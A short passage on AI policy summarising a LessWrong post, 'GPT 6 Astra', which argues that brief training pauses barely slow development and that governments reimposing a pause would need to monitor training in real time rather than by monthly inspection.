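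The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra* argues that these pauses may not even delay development much. It infers that OpenAI trained a model a generation ahead of Astra in little more than a week. If so, a company could lift a two-week pause and have a more capable system before outsiders knew it had resumed. Monthly inspections would also come too late, so governments that wanted to reimpose a pause would need to monitor training as it happened.
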